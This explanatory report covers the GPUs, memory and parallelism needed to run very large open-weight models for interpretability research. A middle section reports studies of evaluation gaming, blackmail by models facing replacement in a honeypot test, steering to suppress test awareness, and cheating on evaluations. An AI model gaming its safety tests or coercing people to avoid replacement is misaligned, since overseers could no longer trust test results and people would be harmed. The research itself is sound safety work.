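# Hardware needed to host and run the largest open-weight models for research

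## What does a researcher need in order to look inside a very large model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard University lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. Models such as Claude and GPT are neither, because their makers offer them only through an API, which lets users send text to a company's servers and get text back.

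Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, want to see the intermediate numbers the model computes as well as the text it produces. Sometimes they also want to change those numbers and watch the effect. Only people given access by the company can do this with a closed model, but in principle anyone with enough hardware can do it with an open-weight model. The largest open-weight models have from 405 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than fit on one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI.

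### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same whatever text the model processes. Most of them are in large matrices.

When a model processes the last token of "The capital of France is", it first looks up "is" in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token. In GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, this vector has 6,144 numbers and passes through 78 layers, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

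Each layer has two blocks. The attention block compares the vector for "is" with the vectors for earlier tokens and brings over information from the ones that match, for example that the country in question is France. The feed-forward block then works on the vector for "is" alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the original length. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. If x is the vector that enters a layer, A the attention block and F the feed-forward block, the layer computes x′ = x + A(x) and passes on x″ = x′ + F(x′), leaving aside some rescaling. By the end of GLM-5, the vector is the original entry from the table plus 156 additions. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream.

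After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get most of the probability here. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the new token.

The activations are all the intermediate numbers in this process: the residual stream after each layer, the output of each block, and the numbers inside the blocks. Unlike the parameters, they differ with every text and take up little space. At two bytes per number, the residual stream for one token in GLM-5 takes about 12 kilobytes at one layer and a little under a megabyte across all 78, while the model's 744 billion parameters take about 1.5 terabytes. A laptop could store the activations that most experiments need, but it is harder to get a machine that can run the model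 to produce them.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, differs from an ordinary transformer in how its layers use earlier representations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a mechanism called Attention Residuals, in which layers retrieve these representations selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) says that the layers read earlier layers' residual streams through an attention score. A late layer can thus draw heavily on the state after one early layer and hardly at all on the state after another. This complicates some experiments, such as adding a vector to the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, the vector stays in the sum that all later layers read, but in K3 its influence also depends on how later layers weight the point where it was added.

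### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the largest well-known example. Each parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion operations per token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids most of that work. In most or all of its layers, many smaller networks called experts replace the single feed-forward block, and a small component called a router sends each token through a few of them. The name "expert" is a little misleading because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Any division of labour among them develops during training.

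*GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Kimi K3 faster, gives the dimensions of one of the model's layers. Each token enters the layer as a vector of 7,168 numbers. The router multiplies this vector by a matrix to get 896 scores, one per expert, adds a correction specific to each expert, and picks the 16 highest. Another matrix compresses the vector to 3,584 numbers, and each of the 16 chosen experts processes the shorter vector. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores, and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. Two more "shared" experts process every token.

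The saving follows from these dimensions. Each of the 896 experts consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. The experts in a single layer therefore hold 29.6 billion parameters, of which one token uses 0.53 billion. K3 has 93 layers, and if all of them had this form, the routed experts would hold about 2.75 trillion parameters, nearly all of the 2.8 trillion that the model stores in total. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, called its active parameters, including the shared experts, the attention blocks and other parts that every token passes through.

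An MoE model needs space for all its parameters, even though it uses only a fraction of them for each token. A researcher can't load just the active parameters in advance, because the router in each layer selects experts only when a token reaches it, and the next token may go to different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, a text of 50 tokens would use about 59 percent of the experts in each layer of K3, and a text of 250 tokens about 99 percent. Real routing is less even, so the true shares are lower, but a researcher who runs a few hundred varied texts should expect to need almost all of the experts at some point.

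### GPU memory, nodes and links

A GPU has its own memory, which is much faster than the server's ordinary memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes and reads them at roughly 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all of its memory in about 24 milliseconds. Model weights stored in the server's ordinary memory have to reach the GPU over a link that carries about 64 gigabytes per second at best, so moving 80 gigabytes takes about 1.25 seconds, some fifty times longer.

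Slow memory delays decode far more than prefill. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a given text in one pass, so it reads each weight once and uses it for many tokens. In decode, it generates new tokens one at a time and has to read the active weights again for each.

During both phases, the attention blocks store data about earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute it for every new token. The cache takes up GPU memory in addition to the weights, and in standard designs it grows with the length of the text.

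The space a model's weights take up depends on the number of bits per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 405 gigabytes at 8 bits, and a little over 200 at 4 bits. Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits. It rounds the numbers, so the quantized model differs slightly from the original, unless the developer trained the model with the low precision in mind, as Moonshot AI did for K3's 4-bit weights.

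Even at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on one H100, so researchers spread such a model over several GPUs. The usual unit is a node, which is one server, most often with eight GPUs. Inside a node of H100s, Nvidia's NVLink connections let each GPU send about 450 gigabytes per second to the others. Between nodes, a typical network connection carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second for each GPU, about a ninth as much.

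The gap matters because GPUs that share a model constantly exchange activations. *GC-MoE K3* describes one way of dividing the work, in which each GPU stores complete experts, with 112 per layer on each of eight GPUs, 56 on each of sixteen, or 28 on each of thirty-two. At each layer, a token's vector has to travel to the GPUs that hold its 16 experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. GPUs can split the work within a wide layer, but spreading the layers across GPUs does not produce a single token any sooner, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Raschka suspects that this is why Z.ai gave GLM-5 only 78 layers when its smaller predecessor, GLM-4.7, had 92.

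Some newer systems extend the fast links well beyond eight GPUs. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on such "supernodes", with 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). That recommendation is for serving many users efficiently, and is not the minimum needed to run the model.

### Levels of access

How much a researcher can learn depends on which of the model's values the software exposes. The most limited access is an API that accepts and returns only text. This is enough for many evaluations, such as asking a model a thousand questions and counting the correct answers or the refusals, but it doesn't directly show how close the model came to answering differently.

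Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually for the token the model produced and a few of the most likely alternatives. With these, a researcher can distinguish a model that answers "yes" with a probability of 51 percent from one that answers "yes" with 99 percent, even if their text replies are identical. But the probabilities describe only the end of the computation, and two models could compute the same 99 percent in quite different ways.

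Full activation access is the ability to read and overwrite activations while the model runs. Commercial APIs generally do not offer it, even for open-weight models. Public weights make this access possible, but to get it a researcher must either control the software that runs the model or use a service built to provide it.

Three widely used methods depend on it:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true, and training one requires recorded activations from at least one layer for a set of labelled texts.
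- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, often interpretable ones, and training one requires activations from a very large number of tokens.
- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to change what the model does, so it requires write access during the run.

If the texts already exist, a researcher can collect activations for a probe or an SAE with prefill alone, which uses each pass over the weights efficiently. Steering experiments usually examine the text the model generates, so the change has to stay in place throughout decode, which produces one token at a time. A linear probe on K3's residual stream needs only 7,168 weights and a constant, but the activations have to come from the full model, so the hardware must be able to access all 2.8 trillion parameters.

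### How large open-weight models have become

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, but the later models in the table below all use a mixture-of-experts design. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported a model with 1 trillion parameters, which Raschka describes as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3's architecture. The French company Mistral released a model of the same total size in October 2026, but with more active parameters. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives the active count as 52 billion.

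| Model | Weights released | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | dense | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | MoE | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | MoE | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | MoE | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | MoE | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
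| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | MoE | 1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | MoE | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two years earlier, but it uses only about a quarter as many for each token. By the two-operations rule, K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. At equal precision, however, K3's weights need about seven times the memory, and a researcher with a small budget has to find that memory before running the model at full speed.

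As of early December 2026, Moonshot AI's K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, appear to be the largest models whose weights anyone can download. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) called K3 the largest open-weight model to date when Moonshot AI published its weights. The same report said that Alibaba would soon release the weights of Qwen3.8, a smaller model with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) gives K3.1 Pro the same parameter count as K3 and attributes its gains to further reinforcement learning. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced an open-weight model, Ergo, and promoted it for speed and low cost.

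## Which research questions need the largest models?

An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single GPU, so a researcher who rents a cluster for GLM-5 or Kimi K3 needs a reason to think the large model has something the small one lacks. Most interpretability researchers have worked with small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduces software and a shared service for experiments on large models, recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a survey of the field.

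One analysis compared the models studied in research papers by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. Where a model had no score, the analysis estimated one from similar models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model at the time, scored well over 80 percent.

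Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering barriers keep researchers from running large models. Even a researcher with enough GPU memory has to adapt the experiment's code to the way the software splits the model across machines. But their survey can't distinguish researchers who couldn't run a large model from those who saw no need to. They also had some reason to stress these barriers, because they had built a service to remove them.

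The survey describes the field up to 2024. Its dividing line is now much less closely tied to size, since Llama 3.1 8B answers about two-thirds of MMLU's questions correctly and would now count as a capable model. Researchers still use small models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open-weight models, the largest with 49 billion parameters, even though researchers have argued that size matters for this subject.

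### Evaluation awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Evaluation gaming means the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Safety test results may then not reflect how the model behaves with real users.

In early 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, a later version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. They used honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test, the model handles a company's email, learns that it is about to be replaced, and finds information it could use to blackmail the person responsible.

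In about a quarter of its runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, but it was similarly likely to blackmail whether or not it voiced this awareness. Of the two large models, only GLM-5 showed signs of acting on such awareness. The contrast with smaller models is therefore based on two large models for awareness and only one for gaming the test.

How much a null result in a small model shows also depends on the number of runs. If a model expresses awareness in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 3 percent, because a model with that rate would show no awareness in 100 runs about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test of 100 runs would very likely reveal a rate of 25 percent but could easily miss a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

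Researchers can test whether awareness causes the better behaviour by trying to suppress the awareness with steering. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested this by training a model to write Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector suppressed the awareness and made the model act as if it were deployed. According to Papernotes, a site that summarises papers, the model was a Llama Nemotron with 49 billion parameters.

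The UK AISI team then tried steering GLM-5 in the blackmail scenario, as Smith describes in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. The team made one vector from the difference between GLM-5's activations on texts about evaluation and texts about deployment, and a control vector from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The control vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector. GLM-5 typically blackmailed when steered towards "bottom shelf". When steered towards "top shelf", it often wrote that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail.

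A rise in blackmail under steering doesn't establish that awareness of being tested had kept GLM-5 from blackmailing, since steering with a vector unrelated to testing can produce a similar rise. The team still thought Anthropic's similar experiments on Claude were probably revealing real gaming of evaluations. It remains plausible that GLM-5 games evaluations, but steering experiments have not yet shown whether it does.

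### Is it size or training?

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which were among the strongest open-weight models of their time, differ from small models in capability and training as well as size. According to its developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026), GLM-5 improved substantially on its predecessor GLM-4.7 and roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on reasoning. Z.ai also trained GLM-5 for long software tasks that require tools, and that training may matter in a scenario where the model plays an office agent.

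The "size" of these models can mean their total parameters or the parameters they use per token. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion, fewer than the dense 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, but both have more in total. If large models recognise tests better because they do more computation on each token, GLM-5 should have no advantage over Nemotron. Any advantage would have to come from its larger total, which gives it more room to store knowledge, or from training.

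Studies of smaller models can help separate these explanations because they include several sizes from the same family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular relationship between evaluation awareness and size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It left out the Qwen models because their patterns looked anomalous, and excluding a family that doesn't fit makes a regular relationship easier to find.

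*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen again. It measured how well probes could distinguish evaluation from ordinary use from a model's activations, and compared each model's best result. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen evaluation text higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

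| Family | Parameters | Best probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 |

As model size increases, the probe's score rises, falls and rises again in Qwen 2.5, while in Gemma 2 it falls steadily. This is hard to reconcile with a universal law that the score grows with size, but it doesn't prove that larger Gemma models contain less information about whether they are being tested. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so a probe has more numbers to fit and can do worse on new texts if it has few examples to learn from. The information may also be there in a form that a simple probe can't read.

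*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested how well open models could detect evaluations, using 37 runs. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed near chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07 on average. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 9B. Switching on a model's "thinking" mode made no reliable difference.

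These figures allow a rough estimate for GLM-5. It has 744 billion parameters, 53 times as many as Qwen3-14B, or about 1.7 powers of ten more. On this trend, its score would be about 0.12 higher than Qwen3-14B's, which is roughly the human level. If only GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters count, the increase would be about 0.03. Both increases are smaller than the 0.17 that instruction tuning added to Gemma 2 9B. The estimate suggests that size alone would make GLM-5 only moderately better at detecting tests, but it extends the trend far beyond the model sizes that produced it, so it is not a reliable prediction.

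Model size could have different effects on whether a model detects a test, mentions it and acts on it. A small model might represent the fact that it is being tested without using that information. Read and colleagues studied what models wrote and did, so the weak trends in probe and detection results don't refute their findings.

Tests of what very large models write and do also suggest that size alone doesn't explain their behavior. Neo Research, an evaluation lab in Singapore, ran a version of the Anthropic test on recent Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, adds that Chinese models had been near zero only months earlier. Kimi K2 already had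 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, so growth in size is a poor explanation for such a fast rise.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar split between families. Kimi and Qwen models voiced awareness in a significant fraction of runs on a task about donations, while most other models rarely did. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* studied closed models, counting it as cheating when a model completed a task by exploiting a flaw in it. It found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and suggested training techniques as a likelier cause.

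Evaluation awareness can depend as much on the scenario as on the model. A Chinese safety evaluation of DeepSeek, reported in 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), found signs of awareness in 77 to 95 percent of cases when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25 to 67 percent when the test looked like ordinary engineering or research. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness that did occur, even in capable models.

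Read and colleagues' result is therefore best taken as a finding about GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It is a good reason to run those models, but it doesn't establish that exceeding some parameter count causes evaluation gaming.

### What carries over from small models

Small models make the most sense for developing methods. Anthropic researchers first used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer in 2023, and applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, the following year. Each failed attempt would have been far more expensive on a large model. The steering work similarly moved from a 49-billion-parameter model to GLM-5.

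A method's findings carry over to other models less readily than the method itself. In a demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B complete "The truth is the" with "lie" by setting the numbers at positions 394, 5490 and 8929 inside layer 16 to 10. A researcher could run almost the same code on Llama 3.1 405B, but would first have to search for numbers with a similar effect, because those positions have no special meaning in the larger model.

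A probe trained on one model usually won't work on another, because their activation vectors differ in length. The best layer to probe may also change. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* found that the location of the evaluation-awareness signal shifted with model size, in ways that differed between model families. A researcher who finds the best layer two-thirds of the way through a small model should search again in the large one instead of collecting activations only at the same relative depth.

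Safety checks on a method also need repeating on the large model. The book-shelf vector had a large effect on GLM-5, and finding that a control had no effect on a small model would not have ruled that out. Researchers can still use a small model while they write the code, choose the texts and discard bad ideas, and use the large one only for the final measurements.

### Matching the model to the claim

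A simple way to decide which model a study needs is to write down the intended conclusion and replace the model's name with "a language model". If the sentence still makes the point, a small model will probably do. If the conclusion is about "larger models", the study has to compare sizes, and if it is about a specific model, the study has to run that model.

| Intended conclusion | What the claim is about | Models to run |
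|---|---|---|
| "GLM-5 blackmails less often when it recognises a test." | one large model | GLM-5 |
| "Larger models recognise tests more often." | scale | several sizes with similar training, up to the largest size the claim covers |
| "Steering can suppress a language model's recognition of tests." | neither | any model that recognises tests |

Claims about the effects of scale are the most demanding to test, because a large model from one company and a small model from another differ in too many ways besides size. Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all dense and with broadly similar training, which makes it useful for such comparisons. If a behaviour appears only in the 405-billion-parameter version, size is a much better explanation than it would be for a difference between Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-5.

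Researchers testing the effect of training should keep model size fixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) did so with four pairs of open-weight models, comparing how often the models exploited loopholes in their tasks before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro could form a similar pair at 2.8 trillion parameters, since TechNode attributes the newer model's gains to further reinforcement learning.

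Some claims about a specific large model, such as how often Kimi K2.5 blackmails, can be tested with only an API that returns text. *Value Leakage* also used this method to test a cause: adding a note that said the task was an evaluation made almost all the models voice more awareness of being evaluated and show less bias. Researchers need the model's activations to look for awareness that it doesn't put into words, or to suppress that awareness without changing the prompt.

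## How many GPUs does it take to hold the weights?

A researcher who needs a large model's activations first has to fit its weights into GPU memory. The basic estimate takes one line:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, a 16-bit number format, so its 405 billion parameters take two bytes each, or 810 gigabytes in total. A node of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is not enough. The H200, a later version of the same chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a node of eight has 1,128 gigabytes and can hold the weights. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the weights take half as much memory and fit on eight H100s with 235 gigabytes to spare.

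DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, so its 671 billion parameters take about 671 gigabytes, some 30 gigabytes more than eight H100s can hold. It therefore needs eight H200s or sixteen H100s. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a model of almost the same size that runs in FP8 on a single node of H200s, which supports this estimate. Converting DeepSeek-V3 to BF16 would double the weights to 1.34 terabytes, slightly more than sixteen H100s can hold, so the model would need sixteen H200s.

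### Scales, unquantized layers and overhead

The formula gives 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. The cloud provider Hyperstack downloaded the checkpoint (the files that hold the weights) and measured it at 1.56 terabytes.

Most of the difference comes from the scales stored with K3's 4-bit weights and from the weights kept at 16 bits. K3's experts use MXFP4, a format in which each block of 32 4-bit numbers shares an 8-bit scale. This adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, so the 2.75 trillion parameters in the routed experts take 2.75 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8, or about 1.46 terabytes. The attention blocks are in BF16, according to NVIDIA (2026), which published a converted version of the model. If the remaining 50 billion or so parameters all take two bytes each, they add 0.1 terabytes and bring the total to 1.56. The match is partly luck, because 2.8 trillion is a rounded figure.

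The layers left at higher precision can affect a model's size more than the choice of 4-bit format. The guide *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* from vLLM, a serving engine (software that runs a model fast for many requests at once), lists two 4-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, one in MXFP4 and one in NVFP4. The NVFP4 files take 1.45 terabytes and the MXFP4 files 1.59, even though NVFP4 needs more bits per parameter (about 4.5, because it has a scale for every 16 numbers). Presumably the MXFP4 version keeps more of the model at higher precision. Adding up the file sizes on the download page is therefore safer than relying on the format's name. The guide gives sizes in tebibytes, which are 10 percent larger than terabytes, and mixing up the two units can make a model seem to fit when it doesn't.

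A GPU also needs room for the KV cache, current activations, compiled code, and the buffers it uses to exchange data with other GPUs. vLLM's guide for Qwen3.8 allows for this by adding 20 percent to the size of the files. For example, the FP8 version takes 2.5 terabytes on disk, so the guide allots 3.0 terabytes of GPU memory.

### GPU counts for the largest models

With these allowances, as a simple rule, the number of GPUs needed is the checkpoint size times 1.2, divided by the memory of one GPU and rounded up to 8, 16, 32 or 64. For K3 on H200s, 1,560 × 1.2 ÷ 141 is 13.3, which rounds up to 16. On H100s the result is 23.4, which rounds up to 32.

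The table applies the rule to five kinds of GPU: the H100 and H200, Nvidia's newer B200 (180 gigabytes) and B300, and AMD's MI355X (288 gigabytes). Nvidia sells the B300 as a 288-gigabyte chip, but the table uses vLLM's figure of 268 gigabytes.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Format | Checkpoint | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 / 405 billion | BF16 | 0.81 TB | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
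| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 / 405 billion | FP8 | 0.41 TB | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 billion | FP8 | 0.67 TB | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 744 / 40 billion | BF16 | 1.49 TB | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.65 trillion / 49 billion | 4-bit experts, rest FP8 | about 0.9 TB | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion / 52 billion | FP8 | 1.1 TB | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
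| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | FP8 | 2.5 TB | 64 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | NVFP4 | 1.45 TB | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | MXFP4 experts, rest BF16 | 1.56 TB | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The counts for Moonshot AI's K3 match the recipes from SGLang, another serving engine. The counts for Qwen3.8 on H200s, B300s and MI355Xs match vLLM's. The other counts are based on memory capacity alone, so researchers should check that the software supports their combination of model, format and chip before renting hardware.

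Some of the parameter counts differ between sources. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives 49 billion active parameters, while Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, gives 52 billion, including the embedding and output layers. The 1.1-terabyte checkpoint size also comes from the guide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 1.65 trillion total parameters, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis lists 1.6 trillion for the preview and 1.7 trillion for the final version. DeepSeek's checkpoint size in the table is an estimate based on the parameter count and the mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers that NVIDIA describes.

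DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5 but needs less memory, because GLM-5's main release uses 16 bits per parameter. An 8-bit version of GLM-5 would take about 0.74 terabytes and run on eight H200s. Similarly, K3 needs fewer GPUs than Qwen3.8 in FP8, even though K3 is larger.

Converting a 4-bit model to BF16 loses this advantage. K3 would grow to 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes, although its weights would be no more precise. With the 20 percent allowance, it would need six H200 nodes instead of two, or four B300 nodes instead of one. A researcher might have to convert the model anyway if the software for an experiment can't compute with 4-bit weights. Qwen published Qwen3.8 in both BF16 and FP8, and vLLM lists 48 H200s or 24 B300s for the 4.9-terabyte BF16 version.

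Fewer GPUs are sometimes enough. A quantized version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s, according to Stanciuc. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a command to run that model on four GB300s, which are B300-class GPUs in servers of four. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* recommends eight H200s or four MI355Xs for that trillion-parameter model. These four-GPU options save money only if a provider rents out part of an eight-GPU server, or servers with four GPUs.

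### Tensor parallelism

Once the weights are spread over several GPUs, the GPUs have to share the computation too. There are three main ways to divide it, and large deployments usually combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the GPUs. Suppose two GPUs share a feed-forward block that turns a vector x into f(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are its two matrices and f is the non-linear function between them. The first GPU stores A, the left half of W₁, and C, the top half of W₂. The second stores the other halves, B and D. They then work as follows:

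1. Both GPUs start with a full copy of x.
2. The first computes f(xA) and the second f(xB). Neither needs anything from the other at this stage, because f treats each number separately.
3. The first multiplies its result by C and the second multiplies its result by D. Each now has a vector of full length that is only part of the answer.
4. The GPUs exchange these vectors and add them. The sum f(xA)C + f(xB)D is exactly what a single GPU would have computed as f(xW₁)W₂, apart from small rounding differences.

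Attention blocks are easy to split because they consist of many separate units called heads. Each GPU computes some of the heads, and the GPUs again add up their partial results. The number of GPUs normally has to divide the number of heads evenly. Qwen3.8 has 64 heads, so 8, 16 or 32 GPUs can share a layer but 12 can't. According to vLLM, the FP8 version would fit into 12 GB300s, but using only tensor parallelism requires 16.

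The GPUs have to finish an exchange before each block can add its output to the residual stream, which happens 156 times in each forward pass of GLM-5. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each exchange involves about 123 megabytes of vectors. With eight GPUs, a standard method of adding the vectors up requires each GPU to send 1.75 times that amount, or about 33 gigabytes over all 156 exchanges. NVLink can carry this in less than a tenth of a second, while a 50-gigabyte-per-second network needs about 0.7 seconds. In decode, each exchange carries only 12 kilobytes, but the GPUs still have to wait for one another 156 times per token. Engineers therefore prefer to keep tensor parallelism within a node.

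### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and gives each GPU, or each node, a consecutive group of layers. With GLM-5 on two nodes, the first could run layers 1 to 39 and the second layers 40 to 78. The residual stream then crosses the slow network only once per token instead of 156 times. K3 requires sending somewhat more data between nodes, because its late layers also use the outputs of earlier ones.

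The drawback is that when only one request is running, each node is idle while the other works. With many requests, the first node can start on the next one as soon as it has passed the previous one to the second node.

SGLang's developers compared three ways of splitting Moonshot AI's K3 across sixteen GB200s. With 32 prompts of 8,192 tokens at a time, a pipeline of sixteen stages, one per GPU, processed 4,550 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 1,652 for tensor parallelism alone and 2,407 for tensor parallelism combined with expert parallelism. With fewer than about eight prompts at a time, the combination was faster than the pipeline, at 1,947 tokens per second per GPU compared with 1,227.

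These were prefill measurements, so they apply most directly to a researcher who runs thousands of existing texts through a model to collect activations for a probe, which is enough work to keep a long pipeline full. Someone who tries one prompt at a time in a notebook can't fill the pipeline and will get faster answers from tensor parallelism.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism applies only to MoE models. Each GPU stores complete experts, and tokens are sent to the GPUs that hold the experts they need. With few tokens, the work is spread unevenly. If sixteen GPUs shared K3 and the router picked 16 experts at random, on average between five and six GPUs would be idle for a given token in a given layer, while the busiest would often run three or more experts. The next layer can't start until the busiest GPU has finished. With thousands of tokens at once, chance differences largely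 even out, although popular experts can still overload a GPU.

The other parts of the model need a separate arrangement. GPUs can split the attention blocks by tensor parallelism, or they can use data parallelism, where each GPU keeps a full copy of the blocks and handles its own requests. Data parallelism avoids communication between GPUs during attention but uses more memory. FriendliAI's command for DeepSeek V4 Pro puts a full copy of the attention blocks on each of four GPUs and divides the experts among them.

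### Why the counts are multiples of eight

Providers usually rent out whole nodes of eight GPUs, and the number of attention heads in most large models is divisible by eight. The common arrangement is therefore eight-way tensor parallelism within each node and another method between nodes. For example, the cloud provider Lambda runs K3 on sixteen GPUs, with tensor parallelism within each of two nodes and a two-stage pipeline between them.

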